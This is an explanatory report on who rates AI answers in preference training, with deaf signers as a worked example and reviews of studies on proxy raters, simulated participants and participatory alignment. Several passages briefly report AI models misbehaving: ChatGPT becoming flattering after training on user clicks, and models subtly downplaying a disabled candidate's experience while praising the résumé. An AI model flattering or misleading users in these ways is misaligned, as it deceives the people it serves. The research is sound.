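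**Annotators may object to the task itself.** A hospital manager might ask a model for a notice telling deaf patients that an app has replaced the interpreters. Two drafts could both be clear, polite and accurate, and a signer who objects to the policy can only help choose the better-written one. Deaf critics raised a similar objection to sign-language gloves when they asked why the signer should have to wear anything. If engineers had asked them to compare two gloves, the data would have shown which one they preferred, but not that many of them wanted neither.

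**The rater does not know.** Many hearing people don't know how a hospital arranges interpreting. The 70% in the example could mean that 40% of outsiders firmly prefer the app and the other 60% guess at random, since 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. The reward model receives the same data as if most outsiders had thought carefully and preferred the app.

Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise, but in this case skipping would make the result worse. If everyone who was guessing skipped the question, the remaining outsiders would all choose the app, and its share would rise from 68.8% to 95.6%. Skipping removes people who realise they don't know the answer and leaves those who are confident but mistaken. It helps only if the developers then pass the question to someone better informed.

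Some of InstructGPT's labellers used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they didn't speak. They could check whether the translated answer made sense, but not whether a native speaker would have found the original natural.

Other objections go unrecorded even when a rater has a clear preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the formula compresses every quality of an answer into one number. A signer may reject answer A because the app is inaccurate, because she fears that the hospital will stop booking interpreters, or because hearing people built the app without consulting deaf people. All three reasons produce the same click, although a more accurate app would address only the first.

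### Filters that reward agreement

Developers have good reason to check raters against each other, because some click at random to finish quickly and others misread the instructions. Without a check, their choices would count as much as a careful signer's. But a filter that treats disagreement as error can also remove raters who know something the others don't.

InstructGPT's screening test is a mild example. Few questions in a general test concern deaf people, so a deaf applicant could disagree with the researchers on all of them and still pass with 75% agreement. She might do worse on sensitive text, however. If she flagged "give deaf people a voice" as demeaning and the researchers had not, her answer would count as a mistake.

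Filtering each comparison has a stronger effect. In the hospital example, developers might ask five people from the same pool to judge each pair of answers. In about nine out of ten comparisons, none of the five would be a signer. The developers could train on the majority's choice, or keep only the comparisons on which at least four people agree.

| What the developers train on | A's share | A's reward lead |
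|---|---|---|
| Every individual choice | 68.8% | 0.79 |
| The majority choice of five raters | 82.1% | 1.52 |
| Only comparisons on which at least four of five agree | 93.4% | 2.65 |

The app's lead has more than tripled, although no rater has changed their mind. The data now looks cleaner, and the reward model will predict it more accurately, so this would register as an improvement on the usual quality checks.

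The same tension arises in newer work that asks people for their reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers to contested questions. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own criteria. A signer could have added "explain how to request an interpreter", which they couldn't have done if they were only choosing between two answers.

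The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four compatible criteria per question, chosen for their high average ratings. If the signer's criterion contradicted a higher-rated one, the core version would probably leave it out. The researchers acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants.

Even in the full version, a criterion that a participant adds is at a disadvantage because other participants never see it and only its author rates it. The scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as an equally well-rated one from a single person. This prevents one eccentric participant from dominating the score, but it also gives less weight to a criterion added by the only signer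 in the pool.

Hitzig and colleagues found that the full and core versions matched the crowd's rankings about equally well, with scores of 0.75 and 0.76, and suggest that the core keeps most of the useful information. This is reassuring about typical participants, but the researchers calculated the crowd's rankings by averaging individual ones, so losing a criterion that mattered only to a few signers would hardly affect the result.

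Whether a filter is legitimate depends on what the developers want from the raters, argues Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training used for InstructGPT. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** raters apply the developers' own judgement to more cases than the developers have time for. Removing people who disagree with the developers makes sense.
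- **Evidence:** raters help establish a fact or a community's views. Agreement is a reasonable check on a fact, but not on the views of a community whose members differ.
- **Authority:** raters have a right to help decide because they represent the public. Removing dissenters defeats the purpose.

Ouyang and colleagues fit the extension role, since they said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. This shows that developers can remove careless raters without requiring the rest to agree.

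Coyne calls it "majoritarian collapse" when developers ignore a minority's ethically important preferences. One cause is that developers recruit raters as representatives of the public but filter their answers as if the raters were noisy copies of the developers. A company that does this can also appear to share responsibility with the public while making the decisions itself.

### Whether good instructions can replace signers

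Developers could reasonably reply that proxy raters, who judge on behalf of a group they don't belong to, can still judge well. They can follow a rule, look up the facts and set aside their own tastes. Judges and doctors who can hear make decisions about deaf people every day. No company could recruit members of every group for every question.

The arithmetic partly supports this. In the hospital example, B would win if the rate at which outsiders chose A fell from 70% to just under 51%. An instruction such as "if a patient signs, prefer answers that explain how to get an interpreter" might achieve this, and would be far cheaper than making signers a third of the pool. If deaf people wrote the instruction, they would influence thousands of ratings without making any themselves.

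Ouyang and colleagues also found that preferences carried over from one set of labellers to another. People who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. In another test, they divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time.

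This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of particular contractors. It is much weaker evidence about deaf patients, because both sets of labellers came through the same companies and the figures average over every kind of question. If one question in a thousand concerned deaf people, a reward model that got all of them wrong would lose at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Researchers have to compare proxy raters with the users themselves to find out how much the two groups differ.

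Instructions also cover only the cases their writers foresaw. Annotators following the rule about interpreters would approve an answer that recommends a video interpreter to a patient in too much pain to watch a screen, like the friend with cancer whom one respondent described to Atwell and colleagues. Coyne accepts that some outsiders may be unusually good at detecting a community's views. A hearing interpreter with deaf parents might be one. But Coyne also cites the argument that often only people in the relevant situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them.

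Even a proxy rater who always made the choices signers would make could not exercise authority for them, because in Coyne's account authority depends on who the raters are, not on whether they are right. Deaf organisations that want a say over technology are asking for more than accurate guesses about their opinions.

Coyne recommends splitting up the judgements instead of asking one pool which answer is better overall. For the hospital question, someone who knows the law could check whether the hospital must provide an interpreter, signers could judge which advice would serve them, and the company could decide how formal the answer should sound. Each group would then judge what it is qualified to judge. The developers would still have to combine the results into a single reward, and Coyne leaves open who should decide how much each group's judgement counts.

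## What is lost when other people rate on the users' behalf

A company loses no accuracy by hiring proxy raters if they choose what the affected users would have chosen. Researchers can test this by giving both groups the same items, as Quandt and colleagues did when they asked deaf and hearing signers to rate avatars. Other studies have compared blind people with sighted people, and disabled people with non-disabled people and AI models. Few participants in those other studies were deaf, so the results apply to signers mainly by analogy. Proxies often judged overall quality well but missed particular things that mattered to users.

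### Blind and sighted readers of image descriptions

Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads web pages aloud or sends them to a braille display. It can convey a picture only if the page includes a description, and sighted people usually write these. Software that describes images often learns from sighted people's descriptions too, as *Cripping AI* points out.

In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) tested whether sighted people judge image descriptions as blind readers do. They placed 18 images in Wikipedia articles and asked sighted crowd workers to describe them for people who couldn't see them. Then 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people rated 68 of the descriptions on five-point scales for overall quality, how easily they could imagine the image, whether the details were relevant, and how well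 the image fitted the article. Sighted participants answered before seeing the image, when they knew no more about it than a blind reader, and again afterwards.

The two groups' ratings correlated significantly on every question, whether or not the sighted participants had seen the image. Both groups also valued descriptions that were relevant to the article. For a photograph of a gazebo and a sculpture in a park, for example, describing the gazebo helps in an article about gazebos but not in one about sculpture. Sighted people can evidently work out much of what a blind reader needs, at least when they know what the description is for.

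Blind participants tended to rate longer descriptions more highly, and length alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in their ratings. Sighted participants showed no such tendency, and popular guidelines often recommend short descriptions. The two sets of ratings looked similar overall, but a reward model trained on the sighted participants' ratings would probably not have learned to favor longer descriptions.

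Correlation also doesn't reveal a constant error. If sighted people rated every description exactly one point higher than blind people did, the two sets of ratings would correlate perfectly, but a developer who relied on the sighted people's ratings might release descriptions that blind readers found inadequate.

Kreiss and colleagues' payments show why developers are tempted to use proxies. They paid most sighted participants $6.15 for 20 to 30 minutes and blind participants $75 for what usually took one and a half to two and a half hours. The costs are not directly comparable, because blind participants also answered open questions. The researchers also had to find blind participants through email lists, because the crowd-work platforms that supply large numbers of raters are inaccessible to blind workers. A developer who recruits only through such a platform excludes blind people, even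 if unintentionally.

Human proxies still did better than one common automatic measure. CLIPScore, which estimates how well a text matches an image, did not correlate significantly with either group's ratings. Its correlation with blind participants' overall ratings was 0.08, and rose to 0.20 when the researchers adapted it to account for the article. Later work has started to build blind people's preferences into automatic measures. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) asked blind and low-vision people about AI descriptions of scenes and used the findings to create training data for a new measure. The participants did not consistently prefer the descriptions by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

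### When sighted feedback helped

In *Sightation Counts*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) deliberately used feedback from sighted people. Earlier research had found that descriptions written by sighted crowd workers were less useful to blind readers than to sighted ones. Kang and colleagues therefore had AI models write the descriptions and asked sighted people only to judge them, which takes less effort than writing.

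Thirty sighted people judged four descriptions of each of about 1,000 school science diagrams. They compared descriptions in pairs, rated each one, and picked its most useful sentence. The researchers turned these judgements into 16,000 pairs of better and worse descriptions, and used them to train two models, one with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 7 billion. Eight blind or low-vision teachers from schools for the blind then compared descriptions the models wrote before and after this training. The table shows how much the training changed the teachers' ratings, in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread around the average.

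| Usefulness to a blind reader | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| As a summary of the diagram | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| For multiple-choice questions | +0.29 | −0.54 |
| For open-ended questions | +1.01 | −0.74 |

The teachers also rated succinctness and diversity. Across all five qualities, the smaller model improved by 0.49 on average and the larger one got worse by 0.17. When the researchers also gave the trained models questions and answers about each diagram, both did better than the originals, by 0.36 and 0.58. The paper's introduction reports a 1.67 gain in usefulness for the smaller model, but no average gain in its tables is nearly that large.

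The smaller model's improvement may not come entirely from sighted people's judgements. Before training it on the preference pairs, Kang and colleagues trained it on 4,000 descriptions written by larger models, and a small model can improve just by copying better models. They also did not train a model on blind people's choices for comparison. The study is evidence that a method that uses sighted feedback can help blind readers, but it doesn't show that sighted feedback works as well as feedback from blind people.

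The division of work is the most convincing part of the design. Sighted people checked whether a description was factual and informative, which requires seeing the diagram, and blind teachers judged how useful it was. This is close to Coyne's advice to give each group the judgements it is qualified to make. A hearing person could similarly check captions against the speech they transcribe. But judging advice about booking an interpreter doesn't require hearing, so the same reasoning would not justify using hearing raters for that task.

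Nine sighted teachers also rated descriptions, but their ratings can't show how well they estimated blind people's needs, because the researchers asked the two groups different questions. The sighted teachers rated how useful a description would be to blind people in general, while the blind teachers rated how useful it was for the three purposes in the table.

Three of the blind teachers in the study also independently stressed that descriptions should be succinct, which complicates the earlier finding about length. Kreiss and colleagues' descriptions averaged 25 words, whereas those in *Sightation Counts* averaged 188. Blind readers may well want more than 25 words about a photograph and fewer than 188 about a diagram. A developer who concluded from the earlier result that blind people like long descriptions would have made the diagram descriptions too long.

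### Comments that non-disabled people find less offensive

Proxies may have more trouble recognising an insult than judging a description. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 comments, mostly from social media. They classed 175 as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. The other 25 had nothing to do with disability or described someone's own experience of it. The researchers asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each for ableism and toxicity, on scales from 1 to 10. Four AI models rated all 200. The average ableism ratings were:

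| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |

Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments almost a point lower than disabled people did, but the two groups rated the other comments nearly the same, so general leniency doesn't explain the gap. Toxicity ratings followed the same pattern. Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments 6.01, compared with 7.07 from disabled people, and the other comments 2.44, compared with 2.55.

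The gap might be smaller in a random sample of comments about disability. The researchers found their comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something offensive or ableist, so they were more likely to pick up remarks that disabled people object to.

### Where AI raters went wrong

Among the AI models, Gemini underrated the ableist comments by more than non-disabled people did, while Claude overrated them. Claude and Llama also rated the harmless comments as significantly more ableist than disabled people did. One of these comments warned that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur that still hurts them. Disabled people rated it 1.33 for ableism, while Llama rated it 6.0 and Claude rated it 6.6. A website that relied on these two models to moderate comments might delete a disabled person's complaint about an insult as well as the insult.

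The models had particular trouble with insults that sound like compliments. One comment told an autistic person to consider autism a gift because it "makes you smart". Disabled people rated its toxicity at 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it at 3.80. A hearing rater might similarly see nothing wrong with praising a deaf person for speaking well.

A model could match disabled people's ratings without understanding why a comment was ableist, and a developer who compared only the ratings would miss this. GPT-4's and Llama's ableism ratings of the ableist comments did not differ significantly from disabled people's. But when Phutane and colleagues showed 40 other disabled people the models' explanations, many found them generic, clinical or judgemental. For example, one comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude said in general terms that this was a misunderstanding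 of disability, while a disabled participant explained that many people who are legally blind have some sight.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The study also provides little evidence about deaf people specifically. Of the 170 disabled people who took part in its two stages, 26 were deaf or hard of hearing. The researchers leave comparisons between groups of participants to larger studies.

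Disabled people in focus groups that Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues described in 2023 had made similar complaints about chatbots' own answers. Participants found the answers subtly offensive and reductive, according to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026). The 2023 paper's title begins "I wouldn't say offensive but...". A rater with that reaction might leave a box marked "offensive" unticked, and the developers would never learn of the rater's reservations.

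A single answer can contain opposite errors. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT compared two résumés that were identical except that one mentioned disability. ChatGPT often overpraised that résumé while subtly playing down the candidate's experience. A proxy rater who noticed only the friendly tone could think the answer was unusually fair.

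Proxy raters could also be too protective. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites research in which autistic workers called a language model "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication. Raters who assume that disabled people need protection from AI might mark down the help these workers valued.

### Models that answer as members of a group

A developer who can't find enough deaf raters could ask an AI model to answer as a deaf person would. Some companies already sell simulated respondents for research. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examines whether such answers resemble what members of a group say about themselves or what outsiders imagine they would say.

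The researchers recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities, including women, Black men, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they thought a member would. The researchers also instructed four models to answer from the perspective of someone with that identity living in America. They then compared each model's answers with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity.

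The models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons when the question was what it is like to have that identity in American society, and in 27 of 48 comparisons on two political questions. Answering as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might see immigration differently because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person's views on immigration may have nothing to do with blindness, but outsiders often imagine that a disability shapes every opinion.

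All six measures use the same answers, so 18 out of 24 comparisons is weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be. "Impaired vision" also included colour-blindness, and colour-blind participants would have written less about being unable to see than a model imitating a blind person. If many of the participants were colour-blind, the result may overstate how badly the models imitated blind people. But the models' answers about being non-binary were also closer to outsiders' imitations than to non-binary people's own answers, in 16 of 24 comparisons on the identity question and 32 of 48 on the political ones.

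Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the text models learn from. Online text rarely records who wrote it, and when a passage mentions an identity, its author may well be an outsider. The problem could be worse for deaf signers because their main language has no widely used written form. Much of what they say about their own lives never becomes text, while hearing people write about them freely.

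The models also made groups look more uniform than they are. When Wang and colleagues sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 usually covered only about three. They raised the "temperature", which makes a model's word choice more random, but GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's. Simulated signers might therefore not have shown the sharp split that Tran and colleagues found over medical settings.

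On the tasks that most resemble preference training, such as judging whether a message was toxic, Wang and colleagues found no such tendency towards outsiders' views. They consider simulated raters more acceptable for this work, for example when labelling a large dataset by hand would cost too much. But they tested these tasks only for race and gender, and identity made little difference to the answers, so there was little disagreement for simulated raters to misrepresent. Phutane and colleagues found that disabled and non-disabled people do rate toxicity differently, so the result may not extend to comments about disability.

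The models in the study date from the summer of 2023 and are far less capable than today's. Wang and colleagues expected the problems to persist in newer models trained on online text in the same way. They made no claim about models that learn from human feedback during their initial training, or from text labelled with its author's identity. A developer who wants to use a current model as a simulated signer would need to test it against real signers.

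Besides costing less, simulated respondents can spare real people from reading distressing material. Phutane and colleagues had to ask disabled people to read abuse aimed at people like them, and offered them mental-health resources and the chance to skip questions. Wang and colleagues accept that a model might replace participants when the material would distress them, or help with a pilot study before researchers recruit anyone.

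### Checking proxies on a shared sample

These errors vary with the proxy and the subject, so a fixed correction to proxies' ratings would not repair them. Non-disabled people underrated ableism in hurtful comments but not in harmless ones. Claude overrated it in both kinds of comment, while Gemini underrated it in both. Developers therefore need to compare each set of proxies, on each subject, with the users they stand in for.

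In an invented example, deaf signers and hearing proxies both judge 200 pairs of chatbot answers. Some pairs are about access, such as how to request an interpreter, and the rest are about everyday matters, such as recipes and holidays.

| Subject | Pairs | Same choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Everything else | 160 | 136 | 85% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% |

On questions about access, the hearing proxies matched the signers' choices less than half the time. A developer who saw only the overall figure of 75% might conclude that hearing proxies were as good as anyone, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The developer could trust these proxies to rate answers about recipes, but not advice about interpreters.

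Forty pairs about access are enough to detect a gap this large. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way for access and about six for everything else, so the ranges don't come close to overlapping. But the developer has to include those pairs deliberately. If only 1% of users' questions concerned access, a random sample of 200 would contain about two such pairs, too few to detect the problem.

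A developer also needs to know how often signers agree with each other. If two signers make the same choice on 90% of the access pairs, the proxies' 35% is a serious failure. If signers agree only 55% of the time, nobody could predict an individual signer's choice very well. Having two signers judge each pair would show which is the case.

The 26 disagreements about access could show whether the proxies' ratings can be improved. If the proxies chose the app and the signers chose the interpreter in 24 of the 26, the proxies err mostly in one direction, and an instruction written by signers might correct this. The developer could then test the instruction by having the same proxies rate new pairs. If the disagreements ran both ways with no obvious pattern, no simple instruction would help, and the developer would have to ask signers directly.

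Such a check need not be expensive. Kreiss and colleagues paid each blind participant $75 to judge 19 descriptions, so 200 judgements at that rate would cost about $800. Judgements that ask for a single choice could cost less, since each of theirs involved about ten questions. Recruiting the right people would probably be harder than covering their pay.

The developer should choose the subjects before looking at the results, preferably with help from signers, who might recognise that a question about a job interview is also about access. Dividing the 200 pairs into 20 subjects of ten would produce false alarms. Even if proxies and signers agreed 75% of the time on every subject, there would be about an 80% chance that they agreed on five pairs or fewer in at least one subject. A developer who finds low agreement on a subject should test it again on new pairs before replacing the proxies.

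## Ways of asking that give affected users more say

When proxy raters do badly on such a check, developers have to ask the affected users themselves. How much influence those users have depends on how developers ask. A laboratory could pay a thousand deaf signers to choose between chatbot answers and still repeat the main failures of sign-language technology. Glove makers set the goal before they spoke to signers, and dataset builders fixed the list of possible signs. Hearing officials judged avatars whose signing they could not follow, and deaf advisers usually had no power to stop a project.

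Since 2022, researchers have tried several ways to give people more influence over AI models. Some let people supply their own rules and criteria, but the organisers have given them much less say in what happens next.

### Choosing whose judgements count

Programs that detect toxic comments usually learn from the majority vote of whoever labelled the data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose a jury instead. The method needs a dataset that records who gave each label, so that a program can learn to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the program draws labellers who fit, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It repeats the draw many times so that the verdict doesn't depend on a few unusual jurors.

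In the invented hospital example, 70% of outsiders and 10% of signers preferred the answer that recommended an app. A jury with six of each would cast an average of 4.8 of its 12 votes for the app, so the answer recommending an interpreter would usually win. The annotator pool would need only enough signers to predict their votes, even if they made up less than a third of it.

Eighteen moderators of online communities put together juries for judging comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the dataset's labellers, which changed the verdict on 14% of comments. A program predicts each juror's judgment individually rather than by group, so six deaf jurors can disagree with each other.

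But the program doesn't ask the jurors about new comments. It predicts what they would say from comments they labelled in the past. The developer decides who is on the jury and might forget to include deaf people. Even a developer who wanted to include them couldn't if the dataset didn't record who was deaf.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) showed how much it matters which people are asked. They recruited 1,500 live participants from 75 countries, paid them £9 an hour, and let them talk to AI models about topics they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", continued with the model they rated highest, and afterwards described what an ideal conversation would have been like.

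The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. The researchers also simulated small panels that each picked one model for everybody. Americans as a whole tended to be better off with a panel of 100 white Americans than with a representative panel of 100 Americans, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the white panel, even though it left non-white Americans worse off.

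These participants could raise a problem no researcher had thought of, but they could only rate the answers the models gave them, and only in English. Kirk and colleagues admit that "participation remains thin", because the people who supply feedback don't usually share in the profits. The team published the data for others to use and did not train a new model on it.

### Letting people write the principles

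In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, so people can influence its behaviour by writing some of those principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,002 American adults in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The sample resembled the country in age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, 275 statements remained.

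The researchers selected statements with a formula meant to protect minorities. Polis groups people by how they vote, and it found two groups here. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other that agrees. If 90% of each group agrees, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement that everyone in one group supported would fail if only half of the other group did.

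Signers would make up less than 1% of such a sample and probably wouldn't form their own voting group, so a principle such as "recommend an app before an interpreter" could score about 0.81 even if every signer voted against it. If signers counted as a third group and 10% of them agreed with the principle, the score would drop to 0.08. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, a fair criticism for minorities too small for Polis to detect.

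Giving every small community its own group would make it harder for statements to pass. With four groups, a statement that 90% of each group supported would score only 0.66 and fail. Developers could instead score each statement by its support in the least supportive group, which does not fall just because there are more groups.

The process did produce a principle on disability that had no close match in the constitution Anthropic was using. The principle, which combines three submitted statements, is to choose the answer that is most understanding of disabled people and adapts best to their needs. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. It scored almost the same as the other model in language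 and mathematics.

This is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour, but the evaluation relied on standard tests and hired raters. A model could avoid stereotypes about disabled people and still give a deaf patient useless advice. The principle doesn't mention interpreters, so an AI judge might decide the app was the more accessible option.

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) involved far fewer people but let them discuss their reasons. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, held eight 90-minute focus groups with 44 Americans, with two groups each for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants, and paid participants $75 an hour. Participants rated sample chatbot conversations for appropriateness, discussed them, and rated them again. In one sample, the chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years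 in the industry made them ineligible for a scholarship. One participant said the chatbot should have said it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could.

The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules and asked outside experts to check that the wording was faithful. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the themes in these rules, compared with none in Anthropic's rules for Claude and 4% in those for Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. Avoiding harm accounted for 11%, compared with about 30% for Claude and 38% for Sparrow. This lower share may reflect the choice of conversations rather than less concern about harm. The researchers had picked ambiguous conversations and left out very toxic ones, so participants had fewer obvious harms to object to.

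Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory, since participants did not use the chatbot, propose rules or control the study. They could still point out missing themes, which the researchers used in later sessions. The researchers did not train a model on the rules, so it is unknown whether the rules would make a model less harmful.

A newer project involved disabled people in deciding what counts as a good result. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held hour-long online workshops with blind and low-vision people in Britain. Participants explained how AI images of a guide cane and a braille notetaker should and should not look. The researchers turned these explanations into scoring criteria and explored whether an AI model could apply them to new images. They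 did the same with residents of two Indian states, using objects from their cultures. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members and specialists similarly worked together to create the test categories and judgements for health chatbots.

Signers could likewise define what a good answer about interpreting must contain. An AI judge could then check thousands of answers against those criteria, without signers having to read each one. But Johnson and colleagues found several limitations in their AI judges, so signers would still need to check a sample of the judgments.

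### When all the answers on offer are alike

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines how much choice people get when they compare AI answers. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four answers to everyday requests. Three reflected different values, such as more religious or more secular ones, and the fourth was a standard answer from Meta's Llama model.

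Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 AI models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. The models' answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. Asking one model the same request four times added little variety. On average, only 15% of these sets of four answers included at least one that reflected traditional values. Making the models' word choice more random changed the wording of their answers more than the values they reflected.

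The researchers got better results with a simple instruction. When they asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", 60% of the sets included a traditional one. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second of that kind less likely. They then trained models on different sets of answers, using an AI judge in place of people with particular values. Models trained on ordinary sets hardly learned those values, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

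Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. They paid participants $28 to $90 an hour, and participants explained 44% of their choices. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so other researchers can see where people disagree instead of guessing from pooled data.

Flattery became a problem when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' clicks, but the dataset also suggests that paying people to compare answers does not have to teach a model to flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined English examples in which a user had made a claim. People chose the more agreeable answer in 16.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 15.7%.

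But a request for diverse values leaves the model to determine how the answers differ. Asked to advise a deaf patient, a model might write a religious answer, a secular one, a cautious one and a bold one, all recommending an app. A rater who knows how hospitals arrange interpreting would notice that none suggested requesting an interpreter, but could not add that suggestion by picking one of the four.

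OpenAI gave people more say in its 2025 project on the Model Spec, its written rules for its models. Participants ranked four answers, three of which the company had generated to represent different opinions, and could write their own criteria for a good answer. Hitzig and colleagues later found that scores based on such criteria could predict new rankings. A developer could therefore use signers' criteria to score answers they had never seen.

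The participants didn't read the Model Spec. The company had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec's rules, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate support for the rules, because the model had already learned from human preferences and may have relied on those preferences where the rules were vague.

### Who had the last word

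OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned the remaining disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not show participants the final proposals, and acknowledges that it may have misunderstood what participants meant. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises to invest further in public feedback, but a better survey would not by itself give the public a vote in the review.

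The other projects also kept some decisions away from participants:

| | Could participants choose the problem? | Could they supply answers or rules? | Who or what judged the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | No | No | Predicted votes of jurors the developer chose |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, in their own conversations | No, but they could describe a better conversation | Participants |
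| Huang and colleagues | Partly, through their statements | Yes, if moderators accepted them | Hired raters and standard tests |
| Bergman and colleagues | Partly, by naming missing themes | They suggested better replies, but researchers wrote the rules | Nobody tested a model with the rules |
| Johnson and colleagues | No | Yes, as criteria for images | An AI model using the criteria |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly, by writing some prompts | No, but many explained their choices | An AI judge |
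| OpenAI | No | Yes, as criteria | Staff in an internal review |

None of these publications describes a right for participants to stop the project. There are good reasons to limit such a right, since 44 people in focus groups should not decide whether a company may release a chatbot. But participants couldn't block the parts that concerned them either. Huang and colleagues note that their process did not cover decisions about how a company is run. Their moderators also removed statements that a constitution cannot put into practice, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. They would probably also have removed a signer's statement that hospitals must not buy the model to replace interpreters, because it is about sales rather than the model's answers.

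Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but keeps control and uses their involvement to make its plans look legitimate. They distinguish three forms of participation. Much participation is work, such as labelling images, which people often do without pay or even without knowing it. In consultation, an organisation asks people for their views during a short project. Participation as justice requires a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. By these definitions, the focus groups in *STELA* were a well-paid consultation.

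Sloane and colleagues doubt that technology companies can manage such partnerships, because a product makes money by spreading to new markets without a matching rise in costs. A company may consult people while it develops a product, then sell it in places where it has consulted nobody. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives the example of American companies that involved office workers in designing office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. This improved the products, but did not necessarily benefit the workers who helped and was unlikely to give them more power.

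Companies can also learn from people without asking them anything. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) trains models on the posts that an online community accepts and leaves up, treating them as evidence of its norms. Raters and specialists preferred the resulting answers to those from simpler methods. But *Power to the People?* points out that people can participate only if they know they are participating. A model trained on a deaf forum that bans posts about new inventions might learn to avoid the subject, but it would not learn why the members object or what would change their minds.

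### A procedure for one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory wants its chatbot to give deaf users better answers. It could combine the most useful parts of these projects:

1. Before collecting any data, the laboratory and a panel of deaf people agree in writing what the panel can block.
2. The laboratory recruits 60 signers, pays them for all their time, and asks which problems with the chatbot matter to them.
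3. Signers receive every question in sign language and can answer in sign. Deaf translators put the answers into writing, and each signer approves the translation.
4. Signers rank the chatbot's answers, reject all of them, or give their own.
5. Hearing raters judge some of the same answers. The laboratory uses them for further ratings only on subjects where their choices match the signers'.
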